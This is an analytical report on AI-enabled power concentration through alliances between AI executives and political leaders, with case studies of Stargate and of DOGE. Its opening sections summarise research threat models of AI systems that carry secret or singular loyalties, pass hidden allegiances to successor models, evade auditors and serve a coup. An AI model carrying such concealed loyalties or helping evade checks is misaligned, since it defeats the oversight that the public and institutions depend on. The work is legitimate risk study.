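# AI executives as partners of political leaders

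## Who could use AI to concentrate power, and where alliances come in

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use the term power concentration to mean that a small group makes the important decisions without effective checks by others. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call it extreme when AI has let one actor or a small group disempower most people, and the new order has become too entrenched to contest or reverse. Many non-specialists share the concern. In March 2026, a group including the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, progressives, trade unions and faith organisations announced 34 principles on AI, with avoiding concentration of power as one of five themes, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

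Writers on the subject usually consider separately how AI executives and political leaders could use AI to concentrate power. An AI executive is a person who leads or controls a company that builds the most capable AI systems. A political leader is a head of state or government, together with the officials who act on that person's orders. An executive and a political leader could also gain power as partners. For example, the executive might supply a president with AI that the state cannot build, and the president might give the executive authority that no company has.

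### Why rulers have needed other people

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily. He reasoned that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this was as true of despots as of free governments, since even a sultan can bully his subjects only while his guards think he should be sultan.

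Modern coups fit this picture fairly well. In a military coup, officers send troops to seize important buildings and declare that they now govern. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain the logic in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers do not want to fight their own side, and if there is a struggle they want to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore have to convince each unit that the others have already joined them, which is why they seize radio stations. A tenth of an army can succeed this way if the rest cannot find out what their comrades think. But the new rulers still need a country that works. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because discontent was so widespread.

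An executive coup, or self-coup, is slower. A leader already in office removes the checks on their power by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists and changing the law. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it an authoritarian state. Here too the leader needs help at every step, and has to offer supporters an ideology or justification they can rally behind.

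Companies also depend on willing workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem by Rose Hadshar. Any of those people can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that this need for willing helpers limits how extreme a project can be, and that she expects the limit to disappear once AI can do the work. An owner of enough computing power can copy an AI worker at will and train it to follow the owner's interests.

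The result could be an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize state power without the many human supporters it would once have needed, or it could be something less visible. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them. Company leaders have likewise depended on boards and senior executives. AI could weaken that inner circle as well as the larger workforce beneath it. Hadshar lists reasons power may not concentrate this way, including commercial competition that keeps strong models in many hands and the chance that no developer gets far enough ahead of the rest.

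### Three actors and three risk factors

The most detailed treatment is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar published in April 2025. They name leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state, and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, which they consider far beyond the AI of early 2025. They do not assume that only one company would have such systems, or that the country would already be an autocracy. They argue that AI of this kind would bring three new risk factors.

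The first is singular loyalty, where an AI system openly obeys one person or a small group above the law or its institution. In one of the paper's illustrations, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

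An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while serving someone else. A chief executive who has replaced staff with obedient AI could order those systems to plant a hidden allegiance in the next generation of models. Those models would plant it in their successors, and eventually models with the same allegiance would be helping to run an army whose generals did not know about it.

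Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable systems. In one hypothetical scenario, a president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking tools to themselves. When the legislature resists, the president uses the tools to disable some of the army's robots and take control of the others.

These factors reinforce one another. Someone with sole use of a superhuman adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, or how to hide a loyalty from auditors. They also suit different people. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a president would mostly rely on openly loyal AI systems, because a president has enough political standing to present that loyalty as legitimate. A company, he said, would have exclusive access from the start but would have to keep any loyalty secret.

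Six of the eight illustrative short stories in the Forethought paper center on one person (a president, a chief executive or the head of a state project). The other two feature a company's management and a group of officers. None shows the head of a company working with a head of state to increase the power of both. If the danger of AI is that it makes human supporters unnecessary, the clearest example is a person who needs nobody, which explains the stories' focus on individuals. But supporters become unnecessary only after the AI systems are in place. Until then, somebody has to build the systems and somebody else has to allow their use in the military and government ministries.

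Davidson's rough estimate of the danger has the same gap. Asked on AXRP how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, he said 10 percent and called the number very made up. He reached it by giving two doubtful steps about a 40 percent chance each, which multiplies to 16 percent. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since a coup could come through the company or through the president, and one might add the two chances. That sum leaves out a coup by a company and a president working together. Such a coup isn't necessarily unlikely just because each separate route is, since the partners might remove each other's obstacles.

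Hadshar comes closer to describing a partnership between AI executives and political leaders. In her conversation with Qureshi, she describes a mixture of AI companies, chip suppliers and their home governments pulling ahead of everyone else, with some actors making strategic deals in which each gives the other what it wants. Her 80,000 Hours piece also includes a fictional scenario in which officials and AI executives sit on the same governing council. She doesn't say what any such deal would contain.

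### What an executive and a leader each lack

The tests that criminal investigators apply to a suspect (means, motive and opportunity) also help to show what a deal between an executive and a leader might contain.

An AI executive has models, engineers and computing power to draw on. The executive can use the newest model months before the public can, and could perhaps demand a version without safeguards. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so an executive outside those companies may have to rent computing power from them, which makes control of it less secure.

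The executive has no lawful force or public mandate. Davidson said on AXRP that arms manufacturers, who have plenty of fighter planes, do not stage coups for two reasons. Their weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and committed to the rule of law, and several manufacturers would have to conspire. AI could remove both obstacles if machines replaced the soldiers and one company designed most of the machines, but the government decides whether to replace its soldiers.

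An executive acting alone therefore has a poor opportunity to concentrate power. A company that hid a loyalty in its models could be exposed by stored copies, training records, its own staff, or a testing method invented five years later. Military hardware would also run on many specialised systems, which contractors and security officers would inspect. Davidson thinks hiding loyalties might turn out to be too hard. The Forethought paper describes a way around the government, in which a company builds a vast robot industry and turns it into a private army, but this requires much more capable AI and a state that notices too late.

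Motive is the hardest test to apply because it differs from person to person. The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm that dominates its market has both a reason to seek political influence and the resources to get it, and that economic and political concentration then reinforce each other. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, cites this as a reason to care about who controls the inputs. Davidson sees an early sign of such a motive in Elon Musk, who he says altered the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it would promote views Musk likes. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, was less sure that this urge leads to a coup, because heads of AI companies seem to live comfortably and a plotter would risk being deceived by the AI too. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, assumes a power-hungry chief executive in its story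 of a company takeover and leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is.

A political leader is in nearly the opposite position. The leader commands the armed forces and the police, decides what ministries buy, can invoke emergency powers, and in a democracy can say that voters approved. Leaders also have less need for secrecy. Davidson said on AXRP that a president who wants obedient military AI can ask for it openly and claim a legitimate reason. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he is not confident that its text, written without robots in mind, would forbid an army of machines that simply obey the president.

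Political leaders do not control the best AI systems. Davidson said a president would have to intervene quite substantially in how companies develop AI to get exclusive access to the best systems. A government could take over the companies, but it would still need people who know how to run them. It would also have trouble checking a system for secret loyalties, because the company that built it may be the only organisation able to detect them. Until AI can replace soldiers, a leader also has to work with human ones, and Davidson says soldiers in the United States are strongly opposed to breaking the law.

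A leader who isn't planning a coup may still want AI that obeys. The Forethought paper notes that loyal systems would serve the immediate goals of both heads of state and AI executives, whatever they intend later. War, a pandemic or political unrest could provide the opportunity, because scrutiny weakens when a government is in a hurry.

An alliance would give each side what it lacks. The leader would get models and engineers without seizing a company, and the executive would get a lawful way into ministries and armed forces. There would also be much less need for concealment, because the AI could obey the leader openly. The partners would still have reasons to distrust each other, since the executive could secretly make the AI loyal to himself and the leader could later replace his allies with AI.

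### What counts as a coalition

An executive–state coalition, or alliance, is a continuing exchange in which an AI executive and a political leader each add to the other's power. Stead and Hobbs, following the sociologist Max Weber, define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. So the exchange must leave both partners able to do things that opponents could previously have stopped. It need not be secret or illegal, and neither partner has to be aiming for a coup.

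Ordinary lobbying falls short of an alliance. A company that lobbies wants a particular decision, perhaps a tax rule or an export licence, and offers arguments or campaign money for it. The leader can get much the same from dozens of other firms, and the relationship may end with the decision. Access to leaders is also weak evidence of an alliance, since lobbyists pay for that too. The Fulcrum describes one example of such access, a photograph from a G7 summit in which heads of state share a table with AI chief executives.

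Government purchasing is mostly an exchange of money for a service, though the relationship is often long. If the tax office buys a chatbot, the supplier earns revenue and the president gains no new power over courts, legislators or rivals. A contract can even restrain the government, which cannot change the supplier's terms of use by itself. Purchasing starts to become a coalition when the product lets the leader do something that officials or judges would otherwise block, and the supplier gets a share of public authority as well as a fee.

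In capture, a company gains power by steering the part of government meant to oversee it. The president may gain nothing and may not even know it is happening, as when an agency fills up with people who expect jobs in the industry they regulate.

In coercion, the government gains power by using threats to make a company cooperate. American governments have a lot of leverage over companies. Fortune (2026) judged that continued hostility from the Trump administration could make it harder for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to go public, and at worst could significantly hobble its ability to develop advanced AI. Almost any deal between a company and a state involves an implicit threat of this kind, so coercion is hard to distinguish from alliance in practice. A reasonable test is whether the executive would keep to the arrangement if the threat went away.

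Four questions help to sort real cases: what each side gave, what each got, who could end the arrangement, and what outlasted it. Without answers to the first two, it is hard to tell an exchange from a favour or a threat. The third shows which partner depended on the other, which public displays of friendship tend to obscure. The fourth matters because much may survive a quarrel between the partners, such as a data centre, a legal precedent or software that a ministry can no longer do without.

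One of the Forethought stories shows how the answers can change over time. In 2030 the American government places all frontier AI development under a single project and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. Reeves runs a state project, so he is an AI executive only in a loose sense. The government gives him broad authority and the computing power of a whole industry, and in exchange it gets military technology ahead of any competitor's. At the start the president could presumably dismiss him. Reeves then replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Because he fears what the Pentagon will do with his work, he has them build a secret loyalty to him into everything they develop afterwards. Once the army has deployed drones, tanks and communication networks with this hidden loyalty, only Reeves can end the arrangement. The president discovers this while trying to escalate a conflict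 abroad, when combat robots surround the White House.

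## Stargate: a private data centre project announced at the White House

Stargate is a programme of very large data centres for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Donald Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. He stood with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Larry Ellison, chairman of the software and cloud company Oracle; and Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Only Altman is an AI executive in the strict sense, since OpenAI builds the models and Ellison and Son finance and equip it.

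The same day, OpenAI published *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with SoftBank. It describes a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, including $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. Oracle, Microsoft and the chip designers Nvidia and Arm joined OpenAI as technology partners. The statement mentions American leadership, jobs and national security, but not Trump or any government contribution.

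In person the executives gave Trump a great deal of credit. Ellison told the president that the project would be impossible without him, and Altman said much the same, according to the official transcript, Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025). Son said the partners had signed the day before, on inauguration day, and would not have decided to go ahead "unless you won". He said he had promised Trump $100 billion in December, Trump had urged him to make it $200 billion, and he was now back with $500 billion, which he hoped to reach within Trump's term.

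Trump told reporters that Stargate came on top of a separate pledge of $100 billion to $200 billion from Son, though Son's own account sounds like one promise that kept growing. Trump also said that nearly $3 trillion in new investment had been secured by the end of his first full business day, and that the money would normally have gone to China or other countries. That last claim is doubtful for at least part of Stargate, because Ellison said ten of its buildings were already under construction in Texas.

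### What help was new

Trump said he would use "emergency declarations" to make it easy for the companies to generate power at their own sites. Two days later he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he could approve such plants himself and spare developers years of waiting, as Utility Dive reported.

This could be a valuable favour, because a developer who builds a gas plant next to a data centre can skip the wait for a grid connection. In Northern Virginia that wait had grown from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's June 2026 analysis, *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Trump said in Davos that putting power plants beside data centres was largely his own idea, but Amazon already had a data centre beside a Pennsylvania nuclear plant. Federal regulators had voted in November 2024 against an agreement to expand that data centre's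 power supply.

Trump extended the offer beyond Stargate, saying in the same speech that "anybody will get rapid approvals," according to Fierce Sensors' *Trump calls for 'rapid approvals' and coal for electricity generation*.

The government was already interested in private data centres before Stargate. On January 14, a week before the ceremony, Joe Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites to companies building frontier AI infrastructure (*Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order*, 2025). When a reporter at the Stargate event asked Trump whether he would rescind that order, he said he would not, because opening federal land to data centres sounded like something he would like.

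Trump revoked Biden's order six months later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says he did so because it burdened development on federal land with diversity and climate requirements. In a new order, Trump told agencies to shorten environmental reviews and promised loans, grants and tax incentives to qualifying projects, including any data centre that adds more than 100 megawatts of demand. (New York City draws about 11 gigawatts, or 11,000 megawatts, at its summer peak.) The financial support went beyond what Trump had offered in January, but OpenAI's competitors could again apply for it as easily as OpenAI could.

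Trump later asked the whole industry for commitments in return. In March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed a pledge to build or buy new power for their data centres and to pay for grid upgrades, as Fortune (2026) reported. Energy experts doubted that the promises would do much to slow rising electricity prices.

### Musk's attack on the deal

The loudest objection to Stargate came from Elon Musk, who had just taken a post in Trump's new administration. He had helped found OpenAI but fallen out with Altman, and he now owned a competitor, xAI. Soon after the announcement, he wrote on X, his social network, that the partners did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion.

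GZERO Media's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* quotes Altman's reply to Musk: "Wrong, as you surely know." Altman added that what is good for the country is not always best for Musk's companies, and said he hoped that in his new role Musk would "mostly put America first". The article suggests that Musk may have been partly motivated by jealousy, since Stargate appeared to benefit mainly OpenAI. Jack Corrigan, an analyst at Georgetown University, told GZERO that even if other developers could use the data centres, OpenAI might use its control of operations to give itself an advantage.

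Reporters asked Trump about the quarrel later that week. He said it did not bother him, because Musk happened to hate one of the people in the deal. He also said the government was putting up none of the money, and that he hoped the partners had it, since they were very rich.

Altman and Musk were competing for Trump's approval, so Altman borrowed the president's slogan when he accused Musk, a presidential adviser, of self-interest. Musk had far better access to Trump than Altman did, but could not get him to disown the project. Trump lost nothing by keeping both men close. At the Stargate event, a reporter asked whether he would let Musk buy the video app TikTok, and Trump said he would, adding that he would like Ellison to buy it too.

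Trump then said in front of the cameras that TikTok was worthless without an American permit and worth perhaps a trillion dollars with one, so a buyer should give half of it to the United States in exchange for the permit. Ellison said it sounded like a good deal. Stargate included no such deal, but Trump was openly describing how a president's permission can be priced. The idea of a public share returned in 2026 in proposals for a stake in AI companies.

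Musk was partly right about the money. The joint statement announced an intention to invest $500 billion without saying that anyone had the money, and raising it proved hard.

### What the partners had built by late 2026

After the announcement, OpenAI's staff travelled the country looking for sites where the company could build its own data centres. Longport's *A year after the White House press conference* reports second-hand that executives then realised borrowing would be expensive for OpenAI, and that it would cost much less if a tenant with better credit, such as Oracle, signed the lease and passed the computing capacity on. OpenAI had used that model before, and in July 2025 it agreed with Oracle to develop another 4.5 gigawatts in this way.

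The single new company that Trump had introduced mattered less than a set of separate leases and partnerships. In *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and regulatory filings, identified seven American sites, with more than 9 gigawatts planned by 2029. SoftBank, which was supposed to carry the financial responsibility, was due to own the hardware at only two of them.

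| Site | Planned power (gigawatts) | Owner of the chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Oracle | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Oracle | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Oracle | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SoftBank | Mostly on-site |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Oracle | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Oracle | Grid |
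| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | SoftBank | Grid |

Abilene is by far the most advanced. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, crews were clearing the land by the end of May 2024, almost eight months before the ceremony. The first building was running by around September 2025. A year later Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened by November 2026, bringing the total to 824 megawatts and the capital cost to $31.2 billion.

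The other sites are years behind. Milam County had no computing capacity online in July 2026, and the New Mexico campus was still under construction in September. The estimates don't show how much the partners have spent at unfinished sites, so it is unclear from them whether the partners have spent the first $100 billion, but they did not spend it "immediately", if that meant within months.

Plans also changed without any sign that the White House had a say. In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts. OpenAI's Sachin Katti said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Microsoft then took over the adjacent site.

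State and local governments have had at least as much influence on the building work as Washington. Texas approved the power plant for the Shackelford County campus on November 19, 2026. The permit allows 620 gas engines, as Thomas reported in *Texas Clears the Way* (2026). An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data centre permits until new safeguards were in place. Lordstown has banned further data centres.

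Federal help is clearest at a site that OpenAI did not announce under the Stargate name. In March 2026 the Energy Department presented plans for SB Energy, a SoftBank company, to develop a 10-gigawatt data centre at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. The plant was one of 16 federal sites that the department had listed for such projects, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. The department said that $33.3 billion of Japanese money, promised under Trump's trade agreement with Japan, would go towards the project's gas power. Three members of Trump's cabinet travelled to Ohio for the announcement, and Son spoke there alongside one of them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

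OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August for about 8 gigawatts of computing power at the site. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) thanked the Trump administration for its leadership in redeveloping the land, part of which the Energy Department controls. OpenAI will pay for capacity only as it becomes ready, starting with 800 megawatts in 2028. The rest depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

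A private company, the chipmaker Nvidia, took on much of the financial risk by guaranteeing credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, Nvidia will reportedly cover SB Energy's losses on a sale, up to $105 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. Nvidia has a reason to take this risk because the campus will use only its hardware.

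### Stargate UAE

MGX, a founding shareholder of Stargate, linked the project to a second government. Abu Dhabi, the emirate whose ruler is also president of the UAE, set up the fund in 2024 to invest in AI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, and he also chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. MGX's shareholding therefore gave a senior official of a foreign state an interest in OpenAI's American data centres.

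Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and on May 15 the US and UAE governments announced a campus there with room for 5 gigawatts of data centres. A week later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on that campus. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia, SoftBank and the network equipment maker Cisco also joined. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

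Abu Dhabi had money, land and energy, but it could not get the chips without Washington's approval. American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to send Nvidia's most advanced processors to the UAE, because officials have worried that China might obtain them or use them remotely. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many such chips most countries, including the UAE, could import. Two days before the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule.

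The UAE in turn promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. Even so, the Commerce Department waited until November 2025 to authorise G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, a small part of what a 5-gigawatt campus could hold.

In 2025 MGX also invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, paying with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, which Trump's family partly owns. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and no public evidence shows that the payment affected the chip licences. But the payment makes the partnership harder for outsiders to judge, because Trump may have gained personally as well as politically.

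### What the executives could not have bought

Stargate can be seen as a private deal that the White House publicized. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) took roughly that view at the time, describing OpenAI as taking full advantage of the political excitement around the new administration. Alternatively, the executives may have gained power that money could not have bought. Which view is right depends on the part of the project.

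Publicity explains nearly all of the White House's role in the original $500 billion plan. The money was private, the flagship site in Abilene was well under way before Trump took office, and Ellison's remark that the project would have been impossible without him is difficult to take literally. The size of competing projects also suggests that White House backing mattered little. Epoch AI ranks Abilene third by power for computing equipment, behind Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Musk's SpaceXAI, and a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Anthropic took no part in the ceremony and later came into open conflict with the administration, but its largest site still overtook OpenAI's.

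The case is less clear for electricity. Only a government can grant faster federal approvals and lighter environmental reviews, and a developer in a hurry would value them highly. But the decision on the largest Stargate gas plant was up to Texas, not the federal government, and Trump granted the federal changes to the whole industry, so they gave Altman no advantage over his competitors.

By contrast, the $33.3 billion of Japanese money for the Ohio campus's power plant came through Trump's trade deal, and a company can't buy its way into an agreement between two governments. The money is an enormous benefit to whoever develops the site. Son benefited directly, and OpenAI arrived as the tenant five months later. The land, however, may owe less to Trump's friendship with Son than the ceremony suggested, since Biden's order would also have opened federal land to private developers.

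Stargate UAE is the best evidence that executives gained power through government. OpenAI could negotiate freely with G42, but it needed Trump's officials to license the chip exports. The licences gave OpenAI a foreign base and gave Abu Dhabi's rulers advanced computing power they could not have obtained by themselves. Trump could present the promised investment as a diplomatic success.

Trump's gain is less clear. An executive–state coalition has to add to the leader's power as well as the executive's, and the Stargate announcement mostly gave him credit. He could tell voters that investors trusted him and that America was ahead of China. The published terms give him no power to direct OpenAI's models, or to do anything that Congress or the courts could previously have stopped. The domestic Stargate project therefore looks more like industrial policy accompanied by a good deal of flattery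 than like an alliance. The Abu Dhabi agreement comes closer to an alliance, because each side supplied something the other needed and the exchange continues with every new licence.

Trump's officials can block the next shipment of chips to Abu Dhabi, but they have no comparable power over the Abilene site, where OpenAI and Oracle cancelled an expansion on their own. OpenAI has also signed a 20-year lease in Ohio that will outlast Trump's presidency. The site's first capacity is due in 2028, and his term ends in January 2029.

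## Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency

Elon Musk has held more power inside the American government than any other AI executive. He controls xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, and he also runs the carmaker Tesla. From January to May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office that cut federal spending and staff and gained access to many federal payment and personnel systems. He fell out publicly with President Trump in June 2025 but was sitting beside him again by September 2026.

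### Musk's election spending

Musk's first contribution to Trump was money. *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, by Wright and Leeds-Matthews for CNN, draws on federal filings. About $250 million went to America PAC, a super PAC that Musk had set up for the election and that could raise and spend unlimited sums. Of Musk's total spending, more than $50 million paid for giveaways, including million-dollar prizes, that were supposed to encourage people to register to vote.

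A ruling in March 2024 made this money especially useful to Trump. The Federal Election Commission decided that super PACs could coordinate their door-to-door canvassing with candidates, so Trump's campaign could rely on Musk's committee for work it would otherwise have had to fund itself (Fortune, 2024). America PAC concentrated on first-time voters and people who rarely vote, though how many votes it won is unknown.

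Federal contractors may not donate to political campaigns, because such gifts look like bribes. *Elon Musk Made Off With $16 Billion of Taxpayer Money* (Noah, 2026) argues that the ban has little effect in practice. SpaceX is one of the government's most important contractors, but the law does not stop its owner, Elon Musk, from donating his own money.

### DOGE's legal basis and Musk's position

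Trump created DOGE by executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Only Congress can create a real department, so he renamed an existing White House technology unit, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), put the service under an administrator who would report to the White House chief of staff. It also set up a temporary organisation inside the service that would close on July 4, 2026.

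Trump's executive order gave every agency head 30 days to set up a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. Agencies also had to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records," software and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. The order overrode earlier executive orders that might block this access. It describes DOGE's task as modernising software and does not mention spending cuts. Trump added those on February 26, when he told agencies and their DOGE teams to review contracts and grants.

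The order does not mention Musk either. He joined as a special government employee, a status meant for outside experts whom the government expects to need for no more than 130 days in a year. Such employees can keep their private jobs, and those who work unpaid can usually keep their financial disclosures confidential. But they are still subject to the criminal law that bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances. Musk could therefore keep running SpaceX, Tesla and xAI, but he could not lawfully take part in decisions about their contracts. The White House said he would step aside if he came across a conflict of interest, which left him to decide whether he had one.

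The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later could not confirm that all of DOGE's staff had completed the mandatory steps for avoiding conflicts of interest, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*.

Even Musk's job was unclear. In February 2025 the White House told a court that he was a senior adviser to the president, was not DOGE's administrator and had no authority to make decisions himself, but Trump publicly described him as the head of DOGE. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026), Musk often appeared in the Oval Office, and his associates turned up at agencies with little or no warning and overruled career staff and even Trump's own appointees. Officials gave way because they thought he spoke for the president, so his power rested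 on what Hume called opinion.

### Access to payments and personal records

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service handles nearly 90 percent of federal payments, senators noted in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). DOGE staff asked for access in the first days of the administration, partly so the department could freeze foreign aid payments. The Treasury eventually pushed out a senior official who refused to grant access, according to Government Executive (2026).

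GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) reports that one DOGE employee could view and copy data in three of the bureau's payment systems between January and February 2025. MeriTalk reported that the bureau also gave him the power to create, change and delete data in one of them, apparently by mistake, but that auditors found no sign he had altered anything. He never completed the required security training. GAO did not name him, but the details match Marko Elez, who resigned on February 6 after reports about racist posts on social media. By February 25 he had a job at the Labor Department and access to three sensitive systems there.

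The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), a March ruling by Judge John Bates, is the fullest account of how DOGE's access to data worked at two departments. Luke Farritor, a DOGE engineer, arrived at the Department of Health and Human Services on January 21, 2025. On his second day, the department made him an administrator of its grant payment system, which holds recipients' Social Security numbers. The department later gave other DOGE staff access to its Medicare databases, which contain patients' names, diagnosis codes and medical notes. Another DOGE employee received access to a database with photographs of migrant children who had entered the country alone.

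DOGE wanted the Labor Department's records of unemployment claims, which include claimants' bank details. The department's inspector general kept them under strict controls. On March 20 Trump ordered "unfettered access" to them for the labor secretary and anyone the secretary chose, and the next day the department gave Elez and a colleague access. Musk provided engineers who could use the systems and Trump gave the authority to open them, which let them get in faster than either could have alone.

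In their account of Musk's departure, Flavelle, Davenport and colleagues at the New York Times counted more than 80 data systems, at a dozen or more agencies, that DOGE tried to enter. A president who wants to stop a payment or dismiss a whole office normally needs many officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or ask a lawyer. A small loyal team with administrator rights can bypass some of those officials. Trump gained this ability through DOGE. He had lacked it in his first term, and the Stargate announcement did not provide it.

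Much less is known about what DOGE did with the data. GAO spent 18 months trying to find out. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four agencies gave GAO incomplete information, and that the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage with the audit. GAO titled its own report *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026). These findings do not show that government records reached Musk's companies, but the auditors did not see enough to rule it out.

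### How DOGE used AI

DOGE's use of AI was fairly modest. ProPublica published the best-documented example in June 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a software developer on the DOGE team at the Department of Veterans Affairs, had written a program that used a language model to identify contracts the department could do without. The program gave the model only the opening pages of each contract, and the model's estimates of value were often wrong. It listed some contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million.

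Michigan Public (2025) reported that DOGE revoked Lavingia's access in early May after he gave an interview about the work. He later told NPR that he had expected "some more easy wins" and was surprised by how efficient the government was.

In March 2025, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, gave its staff a chatbot that ran on models from Anthropic and Meta. An engineer who had worked for Musk at Tesla was running the agency's technology arm at the time. Reuters reported in May that DOGE was using a version of Grok to analyse government data and encouraging officials to adopt it. *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), a list of complaints against Musk from the office of Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren, accuses him of promoting AI in government, even as a replacement for staff, when his own company could profit from it.

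None of this comes close to the AI-enabled coup that Forethought describes. In 2025 DOGE got its power from people with access to government computer systems, and the AI models it used were too unreliable to do the work of the officials who left. Musk was valuable to Trump because he had money and could bring in loyal engineers at short notice, and neither advantage is specific to AI companies. A team with the same access and the models of late 2026 could replace far more of the staff.

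### Savings and job losses

Musk said DOGE would cut federal spending by $2 trillion. By the time he left, DOGE claimed on its website to have saved $175 billion, but total federal spending went up. GAO examined the site's "Wall of Receipts", a list of cancelled contracts and grants, and found savings that had never happened and others that nobody could substantiate (Robles, 2026, *DOGE took credit for savings that never happened, watchdog finds*).

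The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the civil service, puts the economic cost of cuts by DOGE and the rest of the administration at more than $165 billion. The figure includes severance pay, legal expenses and the cost of rehiring people. It also includes the estimated benefits lost when research and other work lost grants. Those benefits are much harder to measure, so one can't simply subtract the total from DOGE's claimed savings.

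Hundreds of thousands of federal workers left in 2025, though not all because of DOGE. Many agencies then found they had lost too many workers. The government advertised just over 68,900 jobs in the last five months of 2025 and more than 104,000 in the first five months of 2026, according to a count by NOTUS. Other cuts are harder to reverse. DOGE staff helped dismantle the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran foreign aid programmes, and health organisations in Africa said the loss of aid had hampered the response to an Ebola outbreak.

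DOGE was much better at breaking up organisations than at saving money. That may still have been useful to a president who distrusted the civil service.

### Court rulings on DOGE and on Musk

Unions, states and advocacy groups sued almost at once, over both the access to data and Musk's right to give orders.

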